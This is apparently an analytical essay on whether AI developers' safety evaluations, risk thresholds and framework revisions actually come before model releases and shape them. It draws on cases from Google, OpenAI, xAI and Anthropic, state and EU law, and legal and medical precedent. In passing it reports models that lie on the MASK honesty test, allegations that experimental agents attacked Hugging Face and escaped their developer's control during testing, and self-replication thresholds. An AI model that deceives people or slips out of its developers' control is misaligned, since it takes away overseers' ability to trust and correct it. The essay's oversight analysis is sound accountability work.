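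OpenAI has not always reasoned that way. In the GPT-5 card, it reported separate biology tests of the Pro version, explaining that running attempts in parallel can raise performance and that the ordinary version was already near the High threshold. That seems right, because the closer a model is to a threshold, the less its results can stand in for those of a stronger system built on top of it. Mahajan and the co-author thought it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters covered it too. They would still have bet heavily that OpenAI had not tested Pro as fully as Thinking before release, though only OpenAI knows whether they were right.

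A Google case from the month before, described in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, is more troubling because the company's explanations changed. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google runs new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, asked whether Google had published any new evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the tests of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety tests, and that these supported the launch.

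On February 19, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published its model card. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to Google, the model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted the previous week in Deep Think. Users had apparently used the model for seven days before it had a card, while Google referred them to tests of its predecessor.

Google may well have finished testing the new model before February 12 and only published late, in which case the review could have shaped the decision to release. But the first reply is hard to reconcile with this, because it relied on tests of the old model, which Google would not have needed if it had results for the new one. Google also had time to write up results, since Google (2026) published benchmark comparisons for the updated Deep Think that month, with notes on how it had scored rival models. In August 2025, it had given an earlier Deep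 Think, built on Gemini 2.5, its own model card.

The latest dispute concerns cards that came out on time with parts missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law with three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) sets out the complaint. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers in four areas, including loss of control. It assigned no tiers in any of the three cards. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and it did publish assessments under its Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no loss-of-control category, so there was no obvious substitute for the missing loss-of-control assessment. Either OpenAI assessed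 loss of control and left the results out of the cards, or decision-makers had no such assessment to read at the time of release.

### Whether anyone can match the tests to the product

Models often change while keeping the same name, which the cases above don't take into account. The 2025 *Financial Times* report also described OpenAI testing earlier versions of models than the ones it released, which a former employee called bad practice. OpenAI said that the tested versions were basically identical to the final ones. Readers can't check such a claim unless they can tie the published results to a particular version.

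*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, checked whether the public documents of 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts) linked the model that was tested to the one customers were getting. To meet the audit's standard, the documents had to identify the version the developer tested, give customers a visible identifier for the version they were getting, and explain which changes would lead to new tests or narrow the old safety claims. No provider met the full standard. The auditors also probed some live services and found that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on who hosted it and, within a single service, could behave differently depending on the language of the request. They couldn't tell from outside what caused the differences.

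*Silent Updates* (2026) covers nine providers and found that seven publish numerical safety scores and six document substantial new testing for major releases. The weak point comes after release, when the model a customer uses can change. Google's cloud service, for example, offers model names that always point to the newest stable version, so software that a business built around one model can later run on another.

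Dates are weaker evidence when outsiders can't tell which version of the model was tested. They may know that tests finished in May and that the release came in June, but not whether the May tests were run on the model released in June. The dates are most informative when a model is much more capable than its predecessor, because old results are then least likely to still apply. They matter less for a small fix to a model that was far below every threshold.

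### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The central provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" making a new or substantially modified model available. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part.

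Google would have broken this rule with its Gemini 2.5 Pro card if the rule had existed in March 2025. Calling the model a preview probably wouldn't have helped, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to third parties for use, unless they are mainly developing or evaluating it. The law also forces companies to do some testing before release, since they can't summarise results they don't have.

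The timing rule does much less about the decision to release. Of the five dates, the report must contain only the release date. A company can decide in January to release a model, test it in February, publish the report and launch on the same morning in March, and still comply. According to the bill's findings, in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature intended to create "more transparency", and the timing rule serves that purpose.

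The law can also require indirectly that the review come first. A large developer's published framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the developer must follow that framework. If the developer promises there that the review will come before the decision, it is legally required to keep to that order. But the developer writes the promise, and it also describes how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Deep Think and GPT-5.4 Pro both came out after the law took effect, and both cases would depend on whether the model had changed enough by its developer's criteria.

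SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A spokesperson's assurance that tests came before the release is therefore somewhat more credible in 2026 than it was in April 2025, when a developer risked little more than embarrassment by giving a false one.

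Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for internal use of their models. A quarterly summary can easily arrive after staff have begun using a model, and developers don't have to publish it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so any review could have produced a finding that legally barred release. The legislature and the governor then agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition. The amended act is close to California's law and mostly adds a second regulator for the same paperwork.

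The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating the decision. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable, and to give the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time they put it on the market. They can take up to 15 more business days if they are acting in good faith and supply an interim report first. Even under the code, then, the full report can arrive three weeks after the launch, about as late as the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers of such models since August 2026.

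Enforcement in California has so far not centred on late cards. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on November 16 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The caption of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance statutes. SB 53's penalties, by comparison, are capped at $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

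The state alleges that experimental models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, that OpenAI deliberately leaves out safeguards while it experiments with unreleased models, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that is right, the danger began when the models were first used internally, and a review timed to the public launch would have come weeks too late. The complaint also shows how hard it is to get the internal dates, since lawyers with subpoena power say they received mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

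### How courts treat reviews that come too late

US federal agencies have to study certain decisions before making them and give reasons that withstand later scrutiny, so American courts have spent decades determining whether the study or the decision came first. These rules don't apply to AI companies, but the factual question is the same.

*Metcalf v. Daley*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2000, concerned a proposed whale hunt. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington State, wanted to resume hunting grey whales and needed a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, signed an agreement to propose one on the tribe's behalf. The agency began an environmental assessment only after opponents complained. It signed a second agreement on October 13, 1997, and four days later issued the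 finished assessment, which found that the hunt would have no significant effect on the environment. The commission approved a quota that month.

The court found that the agencies had committed themselves in the 1996 agreement, a year and a half before the assessment. Comparing the assessment only with the quota would have missed this, because the assessment came before the quota. Two of the three judges thought it highly likely that the promise had slanted the assessment. They ordered a new one, under conditions free of the earlier taint, and required the agencies to prove that those conditions had been met. The new assessment, in 2001, again found no significant effect.

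Other courts require more proof. In *Forest Guardians v. US Fish and Wildlife Service* (2010), the federal appeals court in Denver held that an agency has prejudged a matter only if it has irreversibly committed itself to a plan that depends on the study coming out a certain way. The agency may favour an outcome. That standard seems fair for AI companies too, since every developer that spends heavily on training a model hopes to release it. Signing customers for a fixed release date is closer to what the agency did in *Metcalf*.

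Another rule concerns reasons given after a decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had relied on earlier court rulings about trustees' duties to stop a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the order. The commission's lawyers offered better arguments, but the Court refused to consider them because it would judge an agency only on the grounds the agency had used. The commission then reissued the same order with a new explanation, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

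An outsider can apply the first half of *Chenery* fairly directly by giving most weight to the reasons a company offered at release and less to those it offered later, when questioned. In the Deep Think case, that means judging Google mainly on its first answer. The second half is a caution that a company may reach the same decision again after fixing its paperwork, and that the decision may have been right all along.

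*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is a clear example of dates exposing a false reason. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department had requested the question in a December 2017 letter to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act. The published dates suggested that the request led to the decision, but internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since taking office in early 2017. His staff had looked for another agency willing to request it, and he had then approached the attorney general himself. The Supreme Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

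The Court did not object to Ross arriving with a preference, and it thought the evidence before him could reasonably have supported the question. It rejected the decision because his explanation did not match the sequence of events. The judges could see that sequence only because the litigation had produced more than 12,000 pages of internal material. A reader of system cards is like someone who has only the December letter and the March announcement.

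Courts have since become more forgiving about what the studies cover. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. The agency that approved it had written an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages, but opponents argued that it should have studied more closely the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency without dissent, and the majority told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of such studies. The case wasn't about timing, so it didn't overturn *Metcalf*, but judges who defer more to agencies may be slower to find that an agency had already made up its mind.

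The majority added that a flawed study need not undo an approval unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused the project after a better one. That gives a judge a reason to leave a railway's approval in place. But if the same test were applied to an AI company that would have released its model regardless, it would excuse the omission because the review could never have changed the decision.

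## Were the risk thresholds fixed before the results were known?

A company can finish its tests months before a launch and still prevent the results from delaying it, by waiting until it has the scores to decide which ones would be unacceptable. To rule this out, an outsider needs to know whether the company fixed its thresholds before seeing the results. This is easier to find out than the date of a release decision, because companies publish their safety frameworks, usually with a date on the cover.

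### What medical researchers learned

Researchers testing a heart drug that does nothing might measure 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the researchers choose their main outcome at the end, they will usually have a success to report, but if they named it at the start, the chance is only 5%. Publicly naming the main outcome at the start is called registration.

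Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Around 2000, researchers had to start registering that outcome in advance, and of the 25 trials published from then on, only 2 found a benefit.

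Registration may not be the only cause of the change. The later trials had registered and the earlier ones had not, so nobody can separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left new drugs less room to help. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to pick the main outcome after seeing the results, they could have presented about half of the trials as successes, close to the old rate.

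Psychologists have found a similar gap. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 registered reports, which journals accept based on the research plan, before the researchers have any data. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Part of the difference arises because journals tend to publish successes, and they can't select for them when they accept papers in advance. Many of the registered reports also repeated earlier studies, some of which were doubtful. But even among the 30 that tested something new, the data supported the first hypothesis only half the time.

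The freedom to choose which results count after seeing them helps an AI company that hopes to find no danger, just as it helps a drug researcher who hopes to find an effect. Suppose the company runs three independent tests like the invented one from earlier, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and then counts only the most reassuring result. The company will flag a dangerous model only if all three tests do, which happens 51% of the time. Readers who hear about a single passed test will think the chance of danger has fallen from 10% to 2.4%, when it is really 5.1%.

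This can happen without anyone cheating, because every safety test has flaws, and staff who have just seen an unwelcome score will be quicker to notice them.

A written plan also does little good unless somebody compares it with the report. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did that in 2019 for 67 trials in five leading medical journals, and found that only nine had reported their outcomes as planned.

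### How to check a threshold

An outsider can make the same comparison for an AI model in four steps:

1. Find the wording of the threshold on the day testing began. Companies rarely give that day, so the version from a month or so before the release will often have to do.
2. Ask whether any result the company could have got would plainly have crossed the threshold.
3. List every later edit with its date, and note whether it made the threshold easier or harder to cross, or changed what the company must do afterwards.
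4. Put those dates beside the release dates, and ask of each edit whether it changed the answer for a model that the company was about to release.

Many thresholds fail at the second step. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, sets one for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Two honest experts could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the help was significant. The company could solve this by naming a score that counts as significant, and developers often choose such scores internally, as OpenAI does with its warning scores. But outsiders first see those scores in the system card, next to the results, and have to trust the company about which came first. A company that wanted to keep its scores secret during testing could publish a cryptographic fingerprint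 of the file containing them beforehand and the file itself afterwards.

Edits to safety frameworks are now easier to trace. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change. But the rule covers only the document the company uses to comply with the law. Gallagher points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, which has risk tiers but no binding safeguards tied to them. Anthropic's better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

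### xAI's limit on lying

The clearest threshold came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its framework, published in August 2025, barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. MASK treats a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, then checks whether the model contradicts that answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, such as a job in public relations.

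Anyone can apply xAI's limit of a 50% lying rate without judgement. But xAI may have chosen that number after seeing a result. It had released Grok 4, its flagship model, in July, and the model's card, dated the same day as the framework, gave a lying rate of 43%. So xAI probably knew when it set the limit that its main product would pass.

About a week later, xAI released a model that failed. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes a model built for programming that can edit files and run code through other software. The model lied 71.9% of the time. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the card's two reasons for releasing it anyway: Grok Code Fast 1 was weaker than Grok 4 in areas with dangerous uses, and xAI did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant.

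Both reasons could be true, but xAI offered them only once it had a failing score to explain. It had written the framework only days earlier and could have exempted coding models then. The exemption is also odd because the limit was meant to reduce the risk of losing control of a model, and Gallagher argues that this risk is, if anything, greater when a model acts on its own than when it chats. In xAI's favour, it published the 71.9% figure, which a company that cared only about its record might have left out.

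The next scores were much closer to the threshold. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), users can have the model reason before it answers or skip the reasoning to save time and money. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page for business customers, gives lying rates of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it. The model therefore met the threshold only when it reasoned, but customers could use both modes. Grok 4.1 Thinking then scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also places it just below the threshold, which makes sense only if it is the lying rate.

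A single score of 49% is weak evidence that a model is under a 50% limit, and equally weak evidence that anybody manipulated the test. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that really lied half the time would score 49% or lower in more than a quarter of attempts.

A large collection of scores could show more, because without interference, scores close to a limit should land just above it about as often as just below it. Economists call a pile-up on the favourable side bunching. This happened in New York's state exams, which teachers used to mark at their own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Thomas Dee and colleagues found far too many scores just over the pass mark and too few just under it. They estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. The bunching disappeared after the state changed its marking rules.

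xAI's 47% and 49% are two scores within five points below the limit, with none in the five points above it. That would happen by luck a quarter of the time. If there were 20 scores that close to the limit and 17 or more of them were below it, luck would be a poor explanation, at roughly one chance in 800. No developer has published anything like that many scores against a fixed limit, so bunching is for now a test to prepare for.

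Even a clear pile-up would show only that the limit mattered to somebody. The company may have run the test in several ways and reported the lowest score, or it may have kept training the model until it lied less. A developer that ignores its limits has no reason to do either, but only the extra training would mean the review shaped the release decision. To tell the two apart, an outside tester could give the released model new questions of the same kind. The score should stay under the limit if the company made the model more honest, and rise back over it if the company only chose a favorable version of the test.

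Anyone who collects these scores should save each model card on the day it comes out. xAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on August 12 and revised it five days later, and the changelog lists corrected results for MASK and three other tests. Although the corrected results are better evidence about the model, the original card better shows what xAI believed when it released Grok 4.6.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording

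OpenAI defines its thresholds in words, and one revealing dispute was about what the company had to do once a model crossed one. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered the Preparedness Framework's safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model pursues goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

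OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, and it had no robust way to test for that. Outside critics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the same passage.

OpenAI had published the rule ten months earlier and itself classified the model as High, so neither the threshold nor the score was in dispute. But it explained its narrower reading of the rule only when it had a model whose release the broader reading would have delayed. Outsiders can't see what the drafters intended, but they can look for an earlier statement of the autonomy condition. Finding one would make OpenAI's account much more believable.

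The narrower reading is also weak because no test result could clearly require the safeguards if they depend on an ability that OpenAI can't reliably test for. Such a rule fails the second step no matter how early the company wrote it down. A more cautious company could have assumed that the model had the ability until it could show otherwise.

OpenAI had also changed the framework itself close to a launch. It published the current version on April 15, 2025, and the next day released o3 and o4-mini, the first models assessed under it. The new version no longer tracked persuasion, which had been one of four risk categories since 2023. OpenAI said other policies, such as its terms of use, were a better way to deal with persuasion. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI said so publicly.

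The edit probably did not affect the decision to release o3, although the one-day gap between them looks bad. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than Medium for persuasion, and the old framework let it release models rated Medium. Unless o3 was far more persuasive than its predecessors, it would have passed under either version.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind tries to avoid arguments of this kind by using two thresholds for each danger. The company describes the higher one, called a Critical Capability Level, in words. The lower one is an alert threshold on particular tests, which a model is supposed to cross before it reaches the critical level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company examines the model more closely and then judges whether it has reached the critical level.

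In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking. Google DeepMind investigated and concluded that the model was still below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro set off the same alert that November. It solved almost all of the hardest tasks in the company's original set but none in a newer, harder set. Google DeepMind again concluded that the model was below the critical level.

The newer tasks were needed because a test that a model has nearly completed can no longer distinguish a fairly good hacker from an excellent one. Google DeepMind had also described the alert in advance as a reason to investigate, not as the threshold itself. Both facts count against seeing the newer tasks as a way of moving the threshold once a model had reached it. But outsiders still don't know what score on the harder tasks the company would accept as proof of the critical level. If it published that score before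 the next model, outsiders could learn much more from a third alert.

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and 2026. The February 2025 version came out a day before the wide release of Gemini 2.0. The September version tightened the framework by adding a critical level for harmful manipulation, about eight weeks before the release of Gemini 3 Pro. The rule about when to test is weaker, because it lets Google judge whether an update like Deep Think's is big enough to need new tests.

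### Anthropic's eight revisions

Anthropic has changed its thresholds more often than the other developers, and it has also kept by far the best record of doing so. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions of its policy from September 2023 to May 2026, and half of them come with a marked-up copy showing the edits. The policy also ends with a changelog that gives a reason for each revision. There have been eight. One of them, in April 2026, dealt only with oversight, and the other seven affected the thresholds or what follows from them:

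| Date | Main change | Direction | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | Replaced tests named in advance with a written argument that a model is far enough from each threshold; added a threshold for AI research | Mixed | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 22 |
| March 31, 2025 | Added a weapons threshold and split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests early | Mixed | Claude Opus 4, May 22 |
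| May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the list of attackers that stronger security must stop | Looser | Claude Opus 4, May 22 |
| February 24, 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready | Looser | Claude Mythos Preview, April |
| April 2, 2026 | Chose between two readings of the AI research threshold | Harder to cross | Claude Mythos Preview, April |
| May 26, 2026 | Narrowed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | Harder to cross | Claude Mythos 5, June 9 |
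| July 8, 2026 | Excluded one way of crossing the AI research threshold | Harder to cross | Coverage date of the next risk report, July 15 |

The timing shown in the last column could be due to chance, because Anthropic released a notable model roughly every seven weeks over this period. An edit on a random date would have about a two-in-seven chance of falling in the two weeks before a release, so two or three of the eight edits would be expected to do so, and at least three did. The direction of the edits is better evidence, since every 2026 edit that affected a threshold made it harder to cross or removed a consequence of crossing it. The best evidence is whether an edit changed the answer for a particular model.

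#### Giving up tests named in advance

A medical researcher would object most to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance and required a safety margin, so that a model would trigger a warning well before it became dangerous. Anthropic replaced these rules with a requirement to argue that each model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds. Its stated reasons were that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

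The company's experience under the old rules gives these reasons some support. Reviewing its first year under them, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with ones it considered better, although the policy arguably required it to amend the policy first. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. These lapses were small, and at least one came from trying to measure the danger more accurately.

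One of Anthropic's original thresholds also turned out to measure the wrong thing, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. Crossing it would have automatically required stronger safeguards, but Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify them. It now treats the ability as a reason for more testing. The company had fixed the threshold in advance, but keeping to it would have meant spending money and effort on protections it no longer thought were needed.

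When medical researchers find a better measure halfway through a trial, they normally still report the planned outcome and label the new one as added later. Anthropic could similarly have kept publishing the old scores alongside the new argument, so that readers could see when the two conflicted.

In a smaller change the following March, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below. It explains in the policy's changelog that it no longer thought abilities fell into neat levels. The summary on its public web page mentions three other changes made that day but omits this one, so an outsider should read both.

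#### Eight days before Claude Opus 4

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic edited the security standard in AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the package of stronger filters and security that its policy requires for more dangerous models. The old text required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new text also excluded sophisticated insiders acting alone and other insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

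If Anthropic's security would not have stopped a skilled and dishonest employee, this edit meant that the company fell short of its own standard on May 13 but met it on May 15. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting unguarded help with weapons. A trick that defeats the filters for everyone is more likely to lead to that than a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. This argument is sensible, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when no model was waiting to be released.

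But the same release is one of the best examples of a threshold changing what a company did. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, although it had not established that it had. Under the rules at the time, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were far enough from every threshold, so any serious doubt meant that stronger safeguards were required. OpenAI did much the same that July, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it was.

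A precaution of this kind doesn't fit the second step well, because no particular score triggered it. But it shows that a vague threshold can still drive a decision if the company has agreed beforehand to treat a possible danger as a real one. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-5.3-Codex, treating its inability to test for autonomy as a reason to apply fewer safeguards.

#### Pressure on the people who measure

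GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. By early 2026, Anthropic was getting closer to that level. On February 10, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the first of its AI research thresholds, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, in which the thresholds became recommendations for the whole industry and Anthropic no longer promised to follow them if its competitors didn't.

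This is a leading candidate for a threshold that moved as models approached it. But crossing the first AI research threshold would have required only a written case about the risks of misalignment, not a pause, and Anthropic wrote a report of that kind for Opus 4.6 anyway. The thresholds that could have forced a pause were further off.

Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and led the rewrite, as saying those thresholds put the company under an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, because admitting otherwise would have meant slowing down while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. He had been arguing for the change for about a year, but he credits the old policy with pushing the company to build much stronger defences against users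 who try to trick its models into helping with weapons.

His account complicates the case for strict thresholds. In the earlier arithmetic, a company that was going to release anyway preferred an easy test because flags were a liability. Karnofsky describes something similar at a company that intended to act on its flags. The more severe the consequences of crossing a threshold, the more its staff stood to lose by finding that they had crossed it. Softer consequences should lead staff to measure more honestly, but if a company softens them too much, even an honest measurement may not change what it does.

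Another solution is to keep the consequences but have someone else measure the results. Medical trials work roughly this way when an independent committee looks at the results while the drug company can't see them.

#### The AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic's AI research threshold is meant to detect when AI begins to dramatically speed up its own development. It has had three wordings since February 2026, and it is the best test so far of whether rewording a threshold matters, because an outside organisation has checked the result.

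Under the February version, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the overall pace of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, which would be far easier to achieve. In April, Anthropic confirmed that it meant overall progress. In the current policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

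The July edit dealt with a subtler case, in which other sources of progress run out and AI tools do just enough to keep the overall pace steady. Progress would then be much faster than it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process and a steady pace doesn't suggest one. Under the policy, Anthropic now also considers whether the trend is likely to lead to further acceleration.

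That edit came a week before July 15, the date as of which the next risk report would describe the company's models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, openly lists the changes to both thresholds near the front.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, then reviewed the report's section on AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

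The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger word than "plausible". Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's main estimate as a rough doubling in the speed of progress at Anthropic, with a range from about 1.3 times to 3 times. The threshold, a doubling, is well inside that range. Outsiders can't narrow the range much because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

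Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, went further and concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She noted that Anthropic had told potential investors that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company and its critics therefore disagreed about the timing by a matter of months, and nobody can precisely measure the number the threshold is based on.

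The fourth step helps to show which edits mattered. The July edit made little difference, because it excluded cases where the overall pace stays the same and METR found that the pace had risen. The April edit mattered more. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models now multiplied their output about twelvefold, which would have easily crossed the threshold under the reading that Anthropic rejected. Anthropic maintains that it had always meant the other reading, and Cotra's arithmetic suggests that the distinction is reasonable. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so she estimates that their labour may have to speed up about tenfold before overall progress doubles.

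If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed in July, it would have had to get a full outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. It would also have had to delay development and deployment in certain circumstances, for instance if it had a clear lead over its competitors and could not make a strong argument that the risk was contained. In other circumstances, it could have continued both. Both duties apply only once Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so METR's opinion does not trigger them.

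#### The threshold for new kinds of weapons

The effect of the May 2026 edit is harder to trace. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons now covers models that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting one. Anthropic said this better matched the danger it was worried about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worried that the wording leaves out other ways a model could help. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 two weeks after the edit.

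By August, according to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significant help with biological or chemical weapons. That description matches the policy's threshold for existing kinds of weapons, which the May edit did not change. So outsiders can't tell from the report whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old version of the separate threshold for new kinds of weapons.

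Mowshowitz no longer takes thresholds literally. He expects a leading developer to rewrite a threshold that a harmless model has crossed, and to add safeguards to a plainly dangerous model that has not crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good release decisions on this basis. But he would still like them to occasionally honour a threshold they think shouldn't count, and to make a real sacrifice in doing so. No developer has yet publicly held back a model because of a threshold it had come to think was wrong.

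## Is disagreement recorded, and is it answered?

When companies word their thresholds loosely, competent people will disagree about whether a model has crossed one, as METR and Anthropic did about a threshold for AI research. An outsider can check whether a company records these disagreements and how it responds to them. If a review could have stopped a release, somebody should have been looking for reasons to stop it, and somebody in charge should have had to respond to what they found.

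### Four levels of dissent

Suppose a tester thinks that a company's hacking tests were too easy. An outsider might find any of the following:

| Level | What the company publishes |
|---|---|
| No visible dissent | The test scores, and a statement that the tests were thorough |
| Recorded dissent | The tester's objection, with no reply |
| Answered dissent | The objection, and an explanation of why the tests were hard enough or why the company released the model anyway |
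| Effective dissent | The objection, and a change that followed from it, such as harder tests, a corrected system card or a delayed launch |

One review can handle some objections better than others, so it makes sense to rate each objection separately. An outsider can start by writing the objection as a single sentence that could turn out to be false. "Some evaluators expressed concerns" is too vague for the company to answer. The next step is to look for a reply that addresses that sentence, since many replies only repeat the conclusion. The outsider can then compare earlier and later versions of the document to see what changed. The dates also matter, because an objection that arrives after the release can change the document or the next release but not the original decision.

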